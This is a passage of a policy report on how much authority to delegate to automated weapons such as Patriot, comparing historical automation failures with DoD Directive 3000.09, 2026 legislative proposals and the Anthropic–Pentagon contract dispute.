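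That rule gives a machine priority on one narrow question for less than a minute, and the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. TCAS finds other aircraft by querying their transponders, so it cannot detect one whose transponder is not working, a problem a Patriot crew would recognise.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Could people undo the machine's action? | Limit on the machine | If nobody acted |
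|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warnings, 1979–80 | Minutes, up to about 30 | Satellites and radars, at once | Yes, it only warned | Could not launch | No nuclear launch |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Up to about 30 minutes | Radars, but only later | Yes, it only warned | Could not launch | Alert probably went up unchecked |
| 737 MAX | Minutes, with repeated commands | A second sensor the software ignored | At first, then with increasing difficulty | Could repeat without limit | Dive |
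| Air France 447 | About four minutes | Attitude and altitude instruments | Yes, until late in the stall | Gave up control entirely | Probably near-level flight at first |
| Auto GCAS | About 1.5 seconds | Terrain map and navigation data | Yes, by override | One brief pull-up | Recovery |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds | A controller with degraded equipment | No action to undo | Could only advise | Collision |

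The time available only partly explains why some human checks worked and others failed. Petrov reached the right conclusion in under five minutes with little evidence. The crew of Air France 447 had nearly as long, and working speed readings for most of that time, but never understood what was happening. The American officers did well because they had other information to check and knew what to look for in it.

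Automated systems can also use independent evidence without a person's involvement. The repaired 737 MAX compares readings from its own sensors, and at Überlingen the collision-avoidance system's evidence was better than the controller's. People were most useful in the missile warning cases, where someone had to judge whether the warning fit with everything else they knew. An officer could see that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without anyone noticing an explosion, while the software had no rule for checking this.

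The success of Auto GCAS offers little support for automatic fire. Its trigger depends on physical quantities that it measures well, and it doesn't have to judge whether an aircraft is friendly. Its worst likely mistake is a needless climb, while a Patriot's can kill a friendly crew. Its success better supports automating reversible precautions, such as SAC's practice of starting engines on any warning. Even these are safe only if causing harm still requires a later decision. SAC's bombers needed several more orders before they could attack, but the order to ready the Patriot launchers on 2 April 2003 was enough to cause a launch.

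## Current rules and the dispute over delegation

The main American rule on weapons that can fire without a further human decision is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the armed forces and the rest of the department but, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out, not the CIA. Because it is policy rather than law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

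The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and rank them first. Patriot has modes of both kinds. A crew that sets it to fire automatically at ballistic missiles has chosen only a general class of targets, which the directive does not count as selecting a target.

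Because of the word "intended", two weapons with the same software can fall into different categories if the department plans to use them differently. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a wider confusion in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the latest revision kept this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might exercise the judgment hours earlier by deciding to switch on an automatic mode. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision and later co-authored the West Point cadet experiment, told Breaking Defense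 and other reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

### When an engagement cannot go as intended

The directive requires enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This deferral rule is the closest the directive comes to an instruction for unfamiliar inputs.

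The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it is outside those limits. A clock and a satellite receiver can show that a drone has flown too long or too far. Patriot's software had no such signal when it labelled the Tornado a missile. The aircraft's track met the software's criteria for a missile, so nothing the software measured showed that the engagement was going wrong. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might trigger the rule more often, but it would still miss many of those inputs.

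A system that stops firing can also let a missile through, and the Department of Defense allows for this. Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys, lost communications and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", but the department says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Its directive leaves commanders and designers to decide how many wrong shots to accept in order to miss fewer missiles.

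Another provision requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A display that met this standard on 2 April 2003, when the F/A-18 was lost, would have warned that readying a launcher would fire it.

Testers must use realistic conditions, include enemies who adapt, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. These requirements are useful, but they work over days or weeks, which would have been too slow for Patriot's clock error in 1991.

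### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

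The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. Further exemptions cover some non-lethal weapons and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training and human judgment.

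Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles probably fits the exemption for defending bases, although the directive does not name Patriot. The exemption makes sense for fast attacks, but it depends on what the department intends a weapon to engage, not on what the software might mistake for a target. Review by senior officials would be most useful for errors like the one that destroyed the Tornado.

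The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision that requires notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to an earlier requirement on autonomous weapons. Notification lets legislators object to a waiver, but it does not stop one.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

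On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by 5 December, although it may have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but parts of it may be out of date.

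The memorandum instructs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be robust, which it defines to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". That definition addresses off-distribution inputs more directly than anything in the directive. However, it sets no minimum level of performance, so a weapon's developer and the weapon's critics could both claim it supports them.

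A week later, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the directive could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally so that the ally's government would restrict American bases or flights, a danger that accident statistics would not reveal. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including fire based on an AI system's targeting recommendations.

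Congress has considered firmer rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

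Two less prominent parts of the Senate draft might do more to prevent another shootdown. One would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection, which investigators lacked after the F/A-18's loss. The other would require the Pentagon to keep a central register of failures and near misses, which might have connected the early reports of false missile tracks from Kuwait and Jordan.

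The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote that summer that the Senate rules might not pass Congress. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### International talks

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The group of government experts handling these talks decides by consensus, so any one country can block a result. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold wider consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. Such resolutions are not binding, and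 no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement creates no legal duty and does not apply to conventional air defence. The Senate committee's draft would make the principle law in the United States by forbidding the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

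### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also limit delegation through the terms on which they supply software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March coercive and unprecedented. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

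In its June memorandum, the White House made the government's position in this dispute general policy. It told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

The government is reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off a system during a battle, and that a private company could decide which lawful orders soldiers can carry out. But the developer often knows better than the buyer where a model fails. A restriction written into the contract does not create the danger of a sudden shutdown, so the government could address that danger without insisting that the contract permit every lawful use.

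The restriction is also narrow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, cites reports that American forces used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran as part of Maven, a system that finds possible targets for people to assess. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would allow this use even if those people had no time to check the targets. Witnesses raised that concern at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

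### Certification before purchase

ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards that include robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would fill in a standard form listing the tests they had done, representative training data, suitable uses and known failures. The group argues that a weapon's design largely determines how well people can supervise it, so checking it after purchase is too late.

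Patriot's history partly supports this. Tests before the war had shown that its software could misclassify tracks, and a required list of known failures would have disclosed this to buyers and crews. But such a list can include only failures that somebody has found. It would also have omitted the missing radio equipment, the unloaded IFF codes and the poor training, because these problems arose in units long after the Army bought the system.

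The Pentagon has been moving towards faster purchases. A November memo is meant to reform its lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A planned Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, is meant to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Certification could coexist with these plans if it were quick, but a slow process would leave troops waiting for defences against drones that are already attacking them.

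### Three views of how much to delegate

The strictest view is that a person should approve every lethal engagement. Among the major campaign groups, Human Rights Watch comes closest to this view. It wants a treaty that keeps the use of force under meaningful human control, and it considers human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which depends on context that no stored criteria fully capture. Requiring approval also makes a particular person answerable for the decision. It protects a misidentified aircraft when operators are confused, because the system does not fire if they do nothing. Under this rule, the order to ready the launchers on 2 April 2003 would have readied them without firing.

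Supporters of wider delegation argue that some attacks are too fast or too large for people to handle. The Defense Science Board, which had asked for more operator control of Patriot in 2005, praised autonomy in a 2016 study for improving the "speed of decisions in time-critical operations". The risk of losing communications strengthens the case, because an enemy will try to jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that needs permission for each shot is useless if the jamming succeeds. ARI considers this the best argument for autonomy, although it also thinks mistakes are most dangerous when nobody can recall the weapon.

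Hawley thinks the right amount of authority depends on the threat, the setting and how reliable the system has proved. He accepts automatic fire against ballistic missiles, opposed it against aircraft, and doubts that an untrained crew adds any control. The case for varying authority is that any single rule will fail in some situations, since requiring consent for each shot fails in a salvo of missiles and automatic fire fails when many friendly jets are returning.

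### Whether a nominal operator counts as control

Under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised if an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A defender of delegation can say that Patriot meets this definition because its crew can block a launch or abort a missile. An opponent can reply that the damage from the first wrong shot may already be unacceptable. White's F/A-18 was hit within about ten seconds of his seeing the missiles, so in practice the crew could have prevented only a second mistake.

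ARI argues that this kind of supervision turns into "rubber-stamping" under pressure. It proposes that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defence. Patriot's 1987 software had a similar delay, called the operator override time, but units could set it to zero.

A five-second window gives little protection by itself. If 40 drones arrive together and their windows coincide, one operator has an eighth of a second for each drone, yet the weapon still complies with the law. If the operator instead spends five seconds on each in turn, the last decision takes 200 seconds to reach, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in that time. The exclusion for time-critical defence avoids this problem, but it also means the protection does not apply to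 batteries like the ones that fired in 2003.

Requiring approval is open to the same criticism, as the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases show. Supporters of approval can reply that a captain who is mistaken about the target needs a more accurate picture of it. This seems right, but it means accepting Hawley's point that consent is only as good as the information and training behind it.

### Whether testing can cover unfamiliar inputs

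Varying a system's authority with its "demonstrated reliability" requires enough tests to demonstrate that reliability. Patriot hit all five targets in flight tests of its PDB-8 software, but a system with a true failure rate of 45 per cent would still hit five in a row about one time in 20, assuming the tests were independent. Simulations can add thousands of trials, but they cover only the situations their designers thought to include.

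ARI thinks the problem is worse for machine learning, because engineers can trace the logic of older systems like Patriot after an accident, while a trained network's errors are harder to predict. Its example is a network trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Germany or Russia. The contrast is real, but it is still unclear what the Patriot batteries were tracking when they shot down White's F/A-18, even though their code is readable.

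Those who favour delegation reasonably reply that nobody has tested people on unfamiliar inputs either. Patriot crews had hardly practised with false missile tracks before the war. An untested crew is therefore a poor substitute for untested software. Hawley's approach addresses this by limiting automatic fire to the conditions that tests have covered. That helps when the change is visible, such as a new region or a new enemy weapon, but not when an unfamiliar input looks ordinary to the crew and the software does not flag it.

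### Whether delay or misidentification costs more

The Scud that Patriot missed at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers, while the two friendly aircraft Patriot shot down in 2003 had three people on board. On those figures, a commander might accept several wrong shots to stop one missile. The comparison reverses when airliners are nearby, since Vincennes and the Iranian missile unit shot down airliners by mistake, killing 290 and 176 people.

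Supporters of human approval can also point to the political damage that Gallego described and the loss of trust among pilots who have to fly past their own side's batteries. Supporters of delegation can answer that allies also lose trust in a defence that lets missiles through. Neither side can settle this with a general figure, because the consequences and the odds differ from one attack to the next. This favours Hawley's approach in principle, but using it demands more of commanders, who must recognise when conditions have changed and make sure every crew knows the new setting.

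### A silent track during a missile attack

Suppose ballistic missiles are falling on the area a battery defends while friendly jets are returning. A new track comes down fast and does not answer an IFF query. The software labels it a missile, and the crew has 35 seconds before it is too late to launch usefully. The table applies each view to this case. The last two rows apply Hawley's general approach, and which of them holds depends on the speed the battery itself measures.

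| View | May the software fire without approval? | What the crew has to do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every engagement | No | Examine the track and order the shot | No launch |
| ARI's five-second rule | Yes, if the exclusion for time-critical defence applies | Supervise | Launch |
| Wider delegation | Yes | Stop the shot if there is evidence of a friend | Launch |
| Varying authority, at a speed only a ballistic missile could reach | Yes | Supervise | Launch |
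| Varying authority, at a speed a jet could reach | No | Seek a second radar or a controller's report | The default the commander chose beforehand |

Human approval would give the jet some protection if the crew used the 35 seconds to find new evidence. But if the track is a real missile and the crew is busy with other tracks, the same rule lets it through. Wider delegation would let the system fire at the missile without waiting for the crew, but a jet with a broken transponder would then depend on someone noticing the mistake in time.

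Varying authority would have kept the software from firing by itself at a track with the Tornado's true speed, but not at a phantom track whose false speed matched a ballistic missile's, unless the commander also required a second sensor. The approach is also least definite about a slow track when no second source responds. A commander might choose to fire when expecting many cruise missiles and few friendly flights, or to hold fire when expecting a returning strike force.

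Directive 3000.09 could permit any of these arrangements if the department showed that it had tested the weapon realistically, trained the crew and allowed for an "appropriate" level of judgment. The directive does not specify what should happen to this particular track.
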